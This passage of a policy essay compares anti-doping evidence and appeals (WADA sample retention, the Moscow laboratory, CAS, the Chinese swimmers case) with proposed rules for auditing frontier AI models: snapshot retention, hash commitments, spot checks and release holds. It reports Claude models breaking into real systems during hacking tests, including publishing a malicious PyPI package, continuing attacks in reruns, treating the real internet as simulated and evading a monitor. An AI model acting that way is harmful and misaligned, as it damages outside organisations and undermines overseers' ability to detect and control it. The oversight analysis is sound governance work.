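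Better measurement would not make vaguely worded thresholds precise. Before anyone could calculate a decision limit for "many hardened real-world critical systems", someone would have to list the systems, say how many a model must break into and set the success rate that counts. Testers can advise on what is feasible, but these choices depend on how much danger the public should accept. The rule-writers should therefore make them before a model is tested, as WADA does with salbutamol, so that a panel doesn't have to invent the threshold during a case.

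## Whether the evidence can be kept and tested again

Tests of AI models keep improving, so a tribunal in 2028 could run better tests on a model released in 2026, if someone had kept the model. Anti-doping organizations freeze urine so that they can retest it with better methods later. Their experience shows that retesting can reveal a lot, and that the people who hold the evidence can easily spoil it.

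### Two bottles and a freezer

The B bottle of a doping sample stays sealed so that the laboratory can check a positive result from the A bottle against untouched urine. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories (ISL)* (2026), the athlete and up to two representatives may watch the laboratory open the B bottle, and an independent witness attends if the athlete doesn't. If they refuse to sign the paperwork because the seal looks broken, the laboratory must stop and ask the anti-doping organization for instructions. If the B bottle doesn't confirm the first result, the sample counts as negative and the laboratory must investigate the mismatch.

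The laboratory must keep urine samples that test negative frozen for at least three months, and those that test positive for at least six. It may keep either for up to ten years after collection, but whoever requests the longer storage normally pays for it. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing (IST)* therefore requires each anti-doping organization to have a written plan for choosing which samples to keep. Priority goes to samples from medal winners, record breakers and athletes who did unexpectedly well, and to samples that a future test might be able to analyze. An organization that discards a stored sample early without retesting it must record why.

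Article 6.6 of the World Anti-Doping Code lets WADA or the organization that collected a negative sample order a retest at any time. Article 17 allows a case only if the organization notifies the athlete, or makes a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation.

Laboratories can retest an athlete's sample with methods that did not exist when it was collected, but in principle they check only for what was banned then. This is fair because athletes can obey only the rules in force at the time, and nobody is entitled to rely on a weak test. Likewise, an AI developer could fairly object if a tribunal applied a stricter threshold than the one in force at the release, but not if it used a better test.

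Under Article 6.8, WADA may also seize any sample or related data from a laboratory or anti-doping organization at any time, without notice. WADA says it would do so only for good cause, but nobody can challenge its judgement of good cause, and resisting a seizure can count as tampering.

### What old samples revealed

Within months of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the IOC started retesting 948 samples from the Games, mostly for CERA, a blood-boosting drug for which laboratories had just developed a better test. It disqualified five athletes, including Rashid Ramzi of Bahrain, who had won the men's 1,500 metres.

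The IOC retested the Beijing samples in 2016, just before the deadline, and found dozens more violations. One of these was by the sprinter Nesta Carter, whose sample contained the stimulant methylhexaneamine, and his teammate Usain Bolt lost a relay gold medal as a result. The 2008 list of banned substances did not name that drug, but it covered stimulants similar to the named ones in structure or effect, and Carter lost his appeal to CAS in 2018. So the rule against applying new bans to old samples protects athletes less when the old ban was broadly worded. Most AI thresholds are worded more broadly than that, and a developer accused in 2028 would probably argue about what its 2026 threshold meant.

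The IOC began retesting samples from the London 2012 Olympics, and in 2018 it handed the work to the International Testing Agency (ITA), an independent body that now runs Olympic drug testing. According to ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), the two organizations retested 2,727 samples and found 73 violations. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46, because taking away a gold can move several athletes up.

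Most of the 73 athletes had taken anabolic steroids. Laboratories caught them with a test that was not available in 2012, which detects long-term metabolites, the traces a steroid leaves behind. The violations amount to about 2.7% of the retested samples, but this figure is a poor guide to how many athletes doped in London because the testers picked samples by risk, and 36 of the 73 athletes were weightlifters.

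The time limit for London samples was eight years, so retesting ended in 2020, but the last cases took longer. ITA (2022) announced the end of the programme in December 2022, more than ten years after the Games. A medallist who took a drug that became detectable only in 2021 kept the medal. WADA has since extended the limit to ten years for samples collected from 2015 onwards.

### The Moscow laboratory

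Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow had freezers, sealed bottles and WADA accreditation, but these did not protect the evidence. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, also ran the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. At night, his staff there passed bottles of athletes' urine through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. Officers of the Russian security service opened the supposedly tamper-proof caps, and the staff replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier. They sometimes added salt to match the density recorded in the original paperwork.

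Rodchenkov described the scheme publicly in 2016, after leaving Russia. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, found physical evidence to support his account: scratches inside the caps, salt levels that no human body could produce, and male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players. The IOC (2017) used McLaren's findings to order retests of another 138 London samples, from 111 Russian athletes.

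Other evidence was already gone. In December 2014, shortly before a WADA team arrived in Moscow, Rodchenkov had 1,417 samples destroyed, although WADA had asked the laboratory to keep them.

Somebody later altered the laboratory's data too. A whistleblower had given WADA a copy of the laboratory's database in 2017, and Russian authorities handed over the official version in January 2019. The official version lacked hundreds of suspicious results that were in the whistleblower's copy, and it contained planted messages meant to discredit Rodchenkov. WADA could prove the manipulation, which led to new sanctions against Russia, only because it already had a copy that the laboratory did not control.

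The A and B bottles did not help in Sochi because the same people held both in the same building. A second sample protects against a corrupt laboratory only if somebody else holds it. WADA's rules now forbid a suspended laboratory from discarding any sample without written approval. A laboratory that loses its accreditation has 30 days to arrange the transfer of its samples to another laboratory. AI developers would need similar rules, since a company accused of a breach would usually hold the only copy of the evidence.

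### What a stored model has to include

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are only part of the evidence. Testers also need the software and settings that ran the model, and together these make up a model snapshot. A snapshot can show what the model was able to do, but it doesn't show how the company protected the public or what its staff knew. A complete record would have five parts:

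| What to keep | What an adjudicator could check |
|---|---|
| The weights | Whether the model had the dangerous ability |
| The software and settings that ran it | Whether the stored model behaves as it did when people used it |
| The safeguards as deployed, including filters, monitors and standing instructions | Whether the promised protections existed and worked |
| The test prompts, simulated environments, scoring rules and computing limits | Whether the original tests were fair and the results repeatable |
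| Transcripts and logs | What the model did, and whether anyone saw a warning |

The weights and software matter most in deciding whether a threshold was crossed, while the safeguards and logs matter most in deciding whether there was a breach. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an adjudicator would have wanted the monitoring system OpenAI was using internally in February 2026. Developers change filters and instructions much more often than weights, so they would have to save a dated copy after each significant change. Otherwise, nobody could reconstruct the protections in place on a particular day.

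A model is in some ways easier to keep and retest than a urine sample. Frozen urine can degrade, and each test uses some of it up. If too little is left in the A bottle, an anti-doping laboratory may have to split the B bottle in two and treat the halves as new A and B samples. Digital files can be copied exactly, so a hundred teams could test the same model without using it up. Storage is also cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

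But a model snapshot, unlike an athlete's urine sample, could be worth billions. A thief who stole one would have the developer's main product, which, with its safeguards removed, could perhaps be used to attack computer networks. A tribunal that kept snapshots from every developer would be one of the most attractive targets in the world for spies. A developer could reasonably refuse to send its weights there.

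Splitting the key would reduce this risk. The developer would encrypt the snapshot, store it securely, and divide the key into three shares, any two of which could open the file. It would keep one share and give the others to the tribunal and a government testing institute. A thief who broke into the tribunal would get only one share, which could not open the file. The developer could not block a retest, because the tribunal and the institute could open the file without it. The testing would still have to take place on well-guarded computers, possibly the developer's own, with outsiders watching as they do when an athlete's B bottle is opened.

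Some parts of the record are hard to preserve. A test may depend on live websites that later change or chips that data centres later stop using. Testers can simulate whatever is missing, but they have to show that the simulation didn't cause the result.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored test runs. Within a day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into real organizations' systems.

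The tests were hacking exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusions, so without the stored transcripts probably nobody would have found out.

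In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

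Anti-doping laboratories can do something similar. They may keep the raw data from their instruments and search it later for traces of newly understood drugs, without opening a sample bottle. If they find something suspicious, they can go back to the urine sample. Anthropic also went back to its models, which changed its conclusions.

In July Anthropic had reported that an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, and cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better. Researchers later restarted the same model from points partway through the transcript, and in most of these reruns it carried on attacking. The company now says that the stop may have been "a lucky outcome". The transcript accurately recorded one run, but researchers needed the model itself to find out how often it would have behaved differently.

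Anthropic also changed its mind about Mythos 5. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Researchers then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless.

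These reruns have limits. The researchers restarted the models partway through a transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may have carried over from the earlier part. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from websites. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI models to grade the results, and says it could not check all the grades by hand.

The larger weakness is that Anthropic held the evidence, decided what to search for and used its own model to do much of the searching. One of the monitors it tried on the old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing findings that made its July account look too generous. But a less honest company could have run the same search and reported nothing, and no outsider would have had the transcripts to contradict it.

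METR's independent investigation may help. The agreement gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI had given METR a much narrower window after the Hugging Face attack. Both companies chose the terms, whereas a laboratory cannot choose the terms of a WADA seizure order. The request for transcripts had already proved useful, since Anthropic found the January incident while preparing them.

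### Who has to keep what

Anthropic could search its old test runs because it generally stores them as company practice. The law requires much less. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. That would preserve a redacted passage in a safety report, but not the model the report describes.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also promise to keep each model's documentation for ten years after the model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. Ten years is also the limit in anti-doping, where stored urine samples can be retested. The EU documentation only describes the model and its tests, so keeping it does not ensure that the model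 itself can be tested again.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act expressly requires a developer to keep the weights of a model it has retired. The European Commission can demand access to a model, and a state attorney general can demand records in an investigation or order a company to preserve them, as fifteen attorneys general did after the Hugging Face attack. Such orders protect only what the company still has when it receives them. In that case, officials knew what to ask for because OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself, but no official will issue an order about a threshold crossing that nobody has noticed.

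Anthropic made the clearest voluntary promise in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, along with those of future models that it uses heavily inside the company. Its reasons included the models' possible interests, and auditing was not the main purpose. The promise may not cover an early version like the one in the January incident, or a research model that the company never plans to release. It also doesn't cover safeguards or logs.

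Publishing a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, also preserves them, because thousands of people have copies. But outsiders still can't reconstruct the filters and monitoring on the developer's own service.

A retention rule could start by requiring developers to keep the five-part record for every model they release or use widely inside the company. Retesting every model would cost too much, so a tribunal would need priorities like WADA's, starting with models whose hacking scores looked suspiciously low compared with their programming scores.

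### Proving that the stored model is the real one

A developer that stores its own snapshots could hand over a weaker model in 2028 and claim it was the one released in 2026. A hash commitment would expose this without requiring the developer to show anyone the model in advance.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a number 256 binary digits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file. Before a release, the developer would compute

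commitment = SHA-256(secret random number + snapshot)

where the plus sign means joining the two together. The developer sends the commitment to the tribunal, which records the date. In 2028 the developer hands over the snapshot and the random number, and the tribunal repeats the calculation. If the results match, the snapshot is the one from 2026. To cheat, the developer would have needed two different snapshots with the same hash. Finding any such pair would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short file, such as a list of instructions, and checking the guess against the commitment.

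The developer could also hash each of the five parts separately, adding a different random number to each, and then hash the list of five results. Later it could reveal only the safeguards and the other four hashes, and the tribunal could confirm that the safeguards belonged to the original record without seeing the weights.

Each day's hash of the logs could include the hash from the day before. Altering an entry from March would then change every later hash, and the tribunal would notice the change if it had received the original hashes. A chain like this would have revealed the deletions from the Moscow database even without a whistleblower's copy. It would not reveal an event that nobody had logged.

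A matching hash still doesn't prove that customers used the stored model. The developer could have committed to a safe model and served a more dangerous one. To check, the tribunal would send ordinary-looking requests to the public service at random times and save the answers. It could later put the same requests to the stored model. The same model can give slightly different answers on different chips, so testers would estimate how likely the stored model was to produce each saved answer instead of expecting identical wording.

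Suppose the developer secretly used another model for 5% of requests, and each check could reliably tell the two apart. One check would miss the switch 95% of the time, but 60 checks would all miss it only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Spot checks would work less well for a model used only inside the company, because outsiders can't pose as customers. For such a model, the tribunal would need logs or an inspector on the premises.

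A hash cannot restore a deleted model. If a developer committed to a snapshot and then could not produce it, the tribunal would know only that the snapshot was missing. The rulebook should treat this failure as a violation, as anti-doping rules treat a refused test, because otherwise deleting the model would become the easiest defence.

### A 2026 model tested in 2028

Suppose a developer's 2026 framework set a threshold at solving half of a fixed set of 40 hacking tasks, and required extra safeguards past that point. Its new model solved six, so the company released it without them. In 2028 a tribunal's testers open the snapshot and run the tasks again in three ways. The figures are invented:

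| How the testers run the 2026 model | Tasks solved | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| With the original prompts, tools and computing limit | 7 | The developer reported its score honestly |
| With better prompts, but the original tools and limit | 26 | The model already had the ability in 2026 |
| With the tools and computing power of 2028 | 35 | The model would be even more dangerous today |

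The score of 26 shows that the model had crossed the threshold by the day of its release. Better prompts revealed an ability that was already there, much as the steroid test revealed what athletes had taken in 2012. The score of 35 would not have proved this by itself, because new tools can give an old model abilities it didn't have, whereas a new laboratory method can't add a steroid to an old sample. If the model had passed 20 only with the tools of 2028, the right finding would be that it had not crossed the threshold in 2026, although anyone still offering it in 2028 would have to deal with the danger.

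Whether there was also a breach depends on what the developer promised. Under strict liability, the developer is in breach if its promise was unconditional, but not if it promised to act on properly run tests. If it promised to add safeguards unless it could rule out a crossing, the tribunal would have to decide whether six out of 40 was good enough evidence at the time to rule one out. It might not have been if the testers had made only a few attempts with simple prompts.

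The developer would say that nobody could have known. The retest can't show whether that is true, but the transcripts might. If other testers were already using the better prompts in 2026, the developer should have tried them. If its own staff had solved 22 tasks in an unofficial run and left the result out of the report, it would be a case of concealment. If the logs show a serious effort with the best methods available at the time, the developer would have the proof it needs to avoid a fine.

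If a model's weights are public, an order to add the missing safeguards would come too late, because nobody can recall the copies. The tribunal also could not reassign what the developer gained, as the IOC reassigned the London medals. A rival that held back a similar model in 2026 for safety reasons would have lost customers, and a ruling in 2028 could not transfer them to it.

Under current law, a court could well decide that a 2028 claim over a 2026 release was too late. SB 53 sets no deadline of its own, and California's general rule gives the state one year to sue for a penalty created by statute. A tribunal would need a longer limit, though perhaps not ten years, since few models stay in use that long. Five years from the day the developer withdraws the model would leave time for testing methods to improve, and the developer should have to keep the full record until then.

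## Who can appeal, and to whom

A retest in 2028 can show that a developer was wrong in 2026, but it comes too late to stop the release. An appeal might stop it, if somebody has the right to bring one and a court can hear it in time. Anti-doping has a broad system of appeals, though a case involving 23 Chinese swimmers shows how a doubtful decision can still stand.

### From the first hearing to the last appeal

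Under Article 8 of the World Anti-Doping Code, athletes who don't contest a charge by the deadline give up their right to a hearing. If the athlete, the anti-doping organization and the World Anti-Doping Agency all agree, they can skip the first hearing and go straight to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, so they don't pay to argue the same case twice.

Under Article 13, those who may appeal a decision about an international-level athlete include the two sides, the international federation, WADA, the national agencies of the athlete's countries of residence and nationality, and the IOC if the decision might affect the Olympics.

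WADA points out in a comment that the list of those who can appeal does not include athletes who might benefit from a competitor's disqualification. A rower who finished fourth behind a suspected doper therefore depends on one of the listed bodies to appeal.

Each party has 21 days to appeal after it receives the decision. If an anti-doping organization asks for the full case file within the first 15 days, its 21 days start when the file arrives. WADA has until 21 days after everyone else's deadline, so it can wait to see whether anyone else appeals.

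CAS hears some appeals afresh, but in an appeal against one of WADA's own decisions it usually considers only whether the decision was arbitrary. WADA has therefore given its own decisions more protection than anyone else's. Whoever writes an AI tribunal's rules would be tempted to do the same, and governments should not let them.

WADA has used its right to challenge lenient rulings. In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang disputed the testers' credentials during a visit to his home, and a guard broke the casing around his blood sample with a hammer. A panel of the international swimming federation cleared him. WADA appealed, and in February 2020 CAS banned him for eight years.

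### How CAS works and who checks it

In an appeal, each side normally picks one arbitrator from a list of several hundred, and the president of the CAS appeals division appoints the third, who chairs the panel. The International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS), which oversees the court, draws up the list, writes the procedural rules and elects the division's president. Sports bodies directly appoint more than half of the council's members. Those members then choose the rest, including some to represent athletes' interests.

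Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court can annul a CAS award only on narrow grounds, such as a biased arbitrator, a refusal to hear one side or a conflict with public policy. Athletes and clubs have challenged this arrangement repeatedly, and four of the cases led to changes.

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, received a two-year ban in 2009 for abnormal blood values, although she had never tested positive for a drug. She argued that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) was not independent because sports bodies had so much influence over its list of arbitrators. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument by a majority but ruled that CAS should have granted her request for a public hearing. CAS changed its rules, and individuals in disciplinary cases can now normally have a public hearing. In 2022 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let her claim for damages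 continue, again because CAS had denied her a public hearing.

Sun Yang's lawyers found tweets in which the chair of his CAS panel had attacked Chinese people, with references to their skin colour, over the treatment of dogs. The Swiss court annulled the award in December 2020 because of the apparent bias. A new panel heard the case in 2021 and also found a violation, but cut the ban to four years and three months.

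The South African runner Caster Semenya challenged a rule that required some women with naturally high testosterone to lower it before competing in certain events. She lost at CAS and in the Swiss court. In July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that the Swiss court had not examined her case rigorously enough, given that she had no choice but to accept arbitration. It did not decide whether the rule was discriminatory, and the rule stayed in force.

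The Belgian football club RFC Seraing had sold investors a share of its players' future transfer fees, which FIFA prohibits. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld FIFA's penalty, and Belgian courts treated the award as final. In August 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Belgian courts must first be able to check thoroughly whether the award complied with fundamental EU law, including competition law.

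These rulings would affect an AI tribunal too. If governments required developers to accept the tribunal in order to sell models, developers would have no more real choice than Semenya did. European judges would probably expect a full review by an ordinary court, at least on competition and fundamental rights. Such a review would protect developers from a bad tribunal, but it would also give a rich company more chances to delay. Pechstein was still in court more than a decade after her ban.

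### The 23 Chinese swimmers

At a national competition in Shijiazhuang around New Year 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug. Of 60 tests, 28 were positive. The Beijing laboratory did not report the results until mid-March. In June, China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, decided that nobody had committed a violation, because the swimmers had probably eaten contaminated food at their hotel.

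Cottier's *Investigation Report* (2024) gives a day-by-day account of what WADA did next. WADA had appointed Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to establish whether it had favoured China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable.

The evidence for contamination was substantial. The swimmers came from seven clubs but were all staying at the same hotel, and the amounts of the drug in their urine were tiny. One swimmer tested positive, negative and positive again on three successive days. Chinese authorities took 910 samples at the hotel and found traces of the drug on seasoning carts, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood.

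But they took those samples more than two months after the competition, and nobody found out where the drug came from. WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, calculated that each swimmer would have had to swallow a few micrograms, which he thought was a lot for contamination. A colleague also found the explanation hard to believe, but neither could disprove it.

CHINADA released its full file on June 23. The swimming federation therefore had until July 14 to appeal, and WADA had until August 4. The federation filed an appeal to protect its position and withdrew it a week later. WADA's outside lawyers advised that an appeal had little chance of success, and WADA closed the case. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals.

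The German broadcaster ARD and The New York Times made the case public on April 20, 2024, according to Doping Authority Netherlands. Until then, the swimmers who had lost to these athletes in Tokyo did not know there was anything to appeal.

Cottier found no sign of bias towards China and judged WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable. He argued that "doubts alone are not enough" for an appeal, and that WADA would have needed an explanation at least as plausible as contamination. Even a successful appeal would probably have ended in a finding of a no-fault violation, with no ban.

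His legal expert was much harsher about CHINADA, which had not formally notified the swimmers of their results, suspended them or given them a hearing, all of which the rules required. WADA accepted that CHINADA had departed from the rules but argued that the normal procedure would have been difficult during the pandemic. ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* reports that Cottier called WADA's silence about these failures "curious".

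The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) objected that WADA had not used its own investigators. USADA argued that by relying on what the Chinese authorities reported, WADA "bound itself to the facts on the ground" without testing them. Tygart also complained in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA’s Full Cottier Report* that WADA had limited the review to two questions.

USADA makes a good point about the investigators. WADA's decision not to appeal was reasonable on the evidence it had, but it had little evidence partly because it hadn't looked for more. Cottier's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with strict liability, which requires athletes to explain a positive test. WADA had in effect taken on the burden of disproving the swimmers' explanation, which they never had to prove at a hearing.

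WADA also kept poor records. It had not written a formal document giving its reasons, so Cottier had to reconstruct the decision from overlapping email chains. He recommended that WADA keep structured files and end unusual cases with a written memo.

### What the 2027 Code changed

WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) proposed the Independent Review Expert, an outside lawyer whom an anti-doping organization must consult before it drops a positive-test case. It also proposed giving organizations 21 days to tell an athlete about a positive test and another ten days to impose a mandatory suspension.

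The final Code keeps the expert and differs only technically from the version WADA approved in December 2025, according to World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. It is stricter on suspensions than the working group, because a mandatory suspension after a positive test must now start when the organization notifies the athlete.

The expert's role also seems to have grown during the drafting. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process* summarizes the second draft, in which the organization had to copy only WADA when it asked for the expert's opinion. The final text requires it to also copy everyone else who could appeal. If CAS overturns a decision to drop a case, it can now rule on the alleged violation itself instead of sending the case back.

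Under these rules, CHINADA would have had to notify the swimmers, suspend them and let the expert review the evidence before closing the case. The expert can ask for more information but has no investigators, so USADA's complaint would still partly apply. Rivals and the public might still not have found out, since an organization normally needs an athlete's consent to publish a finding of no violation.

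### Nobody can appeal "not crossed"

An AI developer that concludes its model has not crossed a threshold is in roughly CHINADA's position, having looked at the evidence, often with its own testers, and closed the case. But CHINADA had to send its decision to two bodies that could appeal. No outsider can appeal a developer's finding, and the developer may never write it down.

A developer that wrongly decides its model has crossed a threshold adds safeguards it didn't need, and it can correct the error itself. Wrongly deciding that the model has not crossed matters more, because the developer saves money and releases sooner, so it has little reason to look again. OpenAI made a finding of "not crossed" when it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project could criticise that conclusion in public but had nowhere to appeal it.

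Existing courts offer only indirect routes:

| Decision | Who can challenge it | Where | How an outsider could contest "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own finding | Nobody outside the company | Nowhere | No route |
| A judgment in a suit by California's attorney general | The state or the developer | California's Court of Appeal | By persuading the attorney general to sue in the first place |
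| A European Commission decision against a developer | The developer, and rarely anyone else | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law | By persuading the Commission to investigate |
| An emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act | The developer | A hearing arranged by the Secretary of Commerce | By persuading an auditor or the Secretary to act |

These routes mainly protect a developer from a harsh decision. None gives an outsider WADA's most useful power, which is to appeal against a lenient decision. The appeal courts also review decisions less fully than CAS does. California's appeal courts normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and EU judges are usually cautious about overruling the Commission on complex technical questions.

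The EU comes closest to giving outsiders a role. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer. But the Commission decides what to do next, and outsiders would find it very hard to sue the Commission for doing nothing.

A rulebook would have to make a finding of "not crossed" a formal decision before anyone could appeal it. Before each release, the developer would sign a dated finding on every threshold, with reasons, and send it to everyone entitled to appeal, who could then request the test records. As in anti-doping, the time limit for appealing should run from the day the complete file arrives, so that a developer can't shorten the time to appeal by sending documents slowly.

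The rulebook would also have to say who may appeal. Government testing institutes are obvious candidates because they have the skills to recognise a weak test. A central monitor like WADA is another, because it could compare findings across companies. Several bodies should have the right to appeal, since any one of them might be short of staff or under political pressure.

Whether rival developers should be able to appeal is a harder question. They would understand the evidence better than almost anyone, and they lose customers when a competitor skips safeguards. But they would also profit from any delay an appeal caused, even if the appeal was weak. WADA excludes rivals from appealing, which seems right for AI too, although a rival should be able to send evidence to the monitor.

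A watchdog such as the Midas Project has less to gain commercially, but a tribunal that accepted every complaint from the public would soon be overwhelmed. Watchdogs could instead petition the monitor, which would have to reply within a couple of weeks and publish its reasons if it refused to appeal. WADA had no such duty in 2021, and having one would have made it harder to close the case by email.

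The last requirement is a sensible standard for winning an appeal. If the framework requires the developer to rule out a crossing, an appellant could win by showing that the tests were too weak to rule one out. Well-founded doubts would then be enough, though they weren't for WADA in 2021.

### Holding a release while the appeal runs

Under the Code, a decision stays in effect during an appeal unless the appeal body orders otherwise. Applied to AI, that rule would let a developer release its model the day after finding that it had not crossed its risk threshold. Cottier says a CAS appeal usually takes six to 18 months, and a tribunal that slow would mostly rule on models already in use.

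Anti-doping rules address this problem with a provisional suspension, which starts before any hearing. The suspension can end early if the athlete shows that a full hearing is likely to find no violation or no fault. "Likely" here means a well-founded claim backed by concrete evidence, a standard WADA considers somewhat lower than a balance of probability.

An athlete has to ask the anti-doping organization to lift the suspension before appealing to CAS. Sport Resolutions explains that this lets athletes make their case quickly and in their own language. A single CAS arbitrator decides any appeal while the main case continues. Only the suspended athlete can appeal against a suspension, but WADA and the other listed bodies can appeal against a refusal to impose one.

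CAS can also rule very quickly. Since 1996 it has sent each Olympics a temporary division that aims to rule within 24 hours of an application. The division's president chooses the arbitrators from a special list, which saves the time the two sides would otherwise spend nominating them. Ordinary panels can announce a result before they write up their reasons. In October 2026, four days after a hearing ended, one panel ordered the international ice hockey federation to readmit Russian teams, with the reasons to follow, according to CAS (2026). But the federation had made the contested decision in June, so most of the delay came before the hearing.

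The case of the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva shows the danger of deciding so quickly. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, she had already helped her team to first place when a laboratory reported trimetazidine in her sample from December. Russia's anti-doping agency suspended her and lifted the suspension a day later. The IOC, WADA and the skating federation appealed, but the temporary division let her compete. It gave weight to her age, 15, and to the irreparable harm she would suffer if a late test result made her miss the event.

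In January 2024 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) banned Valieva for four years, backdated to the day she gave her doping sample. The American team received its gold medals that August, two and a half years late. Suspending her would have been harsh if she had turned out to be innocent, but letting her skate harmed others.

A hold on an AI release would involve the same choice under uncertainty. A developer would usually lose less from a wrong hold than an athlete does, because a model can be released two weeks late but an athlete can't compete in an Olympics that has ended. The loss could still be large. Customers might move to a rival, and if the model was good at finding software flaws, the people who repair those flaws would have to wait for it.

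A simple calculation shows when a hold is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed, H the expected harm that a hold would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the delay. If the model has crossed, the developer owed the safeguards anyway, so the delay counts as a loss only if it has not. A hold is then justified when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose, as an invented example, that a ten-day hold costs $10 million a day, or $100 million in total. If the chance of a crossing is 20%, the hold is worthwhile when it would prevent more than $400 million of expected harm. If the chance is 5%, it would have to prevent more than $1.9 billion. A tribunal could rarely estimate H precisely, but the formula shows why it should require some real evidence of a crossing and keep holds short.

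One workable rule would let the monitor or a government testing institute request a hold when it appeals, if it can present a well-founded case against the developer's finding. A single arbitrator would decide on the request within 72 hours. If the arbitrator granted the hold, it would lapse unless a full panel ruled within two weeks. The panel would give its reasons later. The developer could end the hold sooner by adding the disputed safeguards. Fixed limits would stop the monitor from using repeated holds as a ban it never had to justify at a hearing.

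The arbitrator should be more willing to order a hold when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because a wrong decision to allow the release would be permanent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters later or withdraw the model, although it can't undo what users have already done with it. It might also release the model to a few vetted customers while the panel deliberates.

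## What the judge can see and publish

An arbitrator with 72 hours to decide whether to delay a release needs the developer's test records almost at once, and some of those records could help a rival or a criminal. Afterwards, customers and critics will want to know the reasons for the decision. Doping panels face a milder version of this problem, which WADA handles mainly by controlling when people get information.

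### Quiet while a case is pending

The 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, which is still in force, sets confidentiality rules in Article 14. Bodies told of a positive test may share the news only with people who need to know, until the organization running the case makes it public. That organization may name the athlete once it has notified them. It may not comment on the facts of a pending case, except to answer public statements from the athlete's side.

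Within 20 days of a final finding of a violation, the anti-doping organization must normally publish the athlete's name and sport, the rule broken, the substance and the penalty. It may choose not to name minors and recreational athletes. WADA's 2027 Code lists automatic publication among the sanctions on individuals.

If a Canadian rower is banned for steroids, the file may contain medical details that should stay private for the rower's sake. But nothing in it would help another rower go faster, so WADA can require publication without harming the competition.

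An AI tribunal could copy the timing of anti-doping announcements, but it should not copy the rule that a finding of no violation stays private unless the athlete consents. The public relies on findings that a model has not crossed a threshold, and a company, unlike an athlete, has no private life to protect. The tribunal should also announce any hold on a release the same day, since customers waiting for the model would notice the delay anyway.

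### Trade secrets, weights and attack details

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Model weights need separate protection because a thief could use them without understanding how they work.

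Courts usually protect trade secrets with confidentiality orders. The developer gives its documents to the other side's outside lawyers and experts, who may use them only for the case and must return or destroy them afterwards. A judge can punish anyone who breaks the order. These orders suit training methods because the harm from a leak is mostly commercial. The experts are the weak point, because few people understand frontier training, and someone who has spent six months studying Google's methods can't forget them on joining OpenAI. The order should bar experts from related work at a rival for a year or so.

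Trade secrets also lose value over time. A training technique from 2026 will probably be worth little to competitors in 2028, so the tribunal could set a date on which sealed evidence becomes public unless the developer shows that it is still valuable to competitors.

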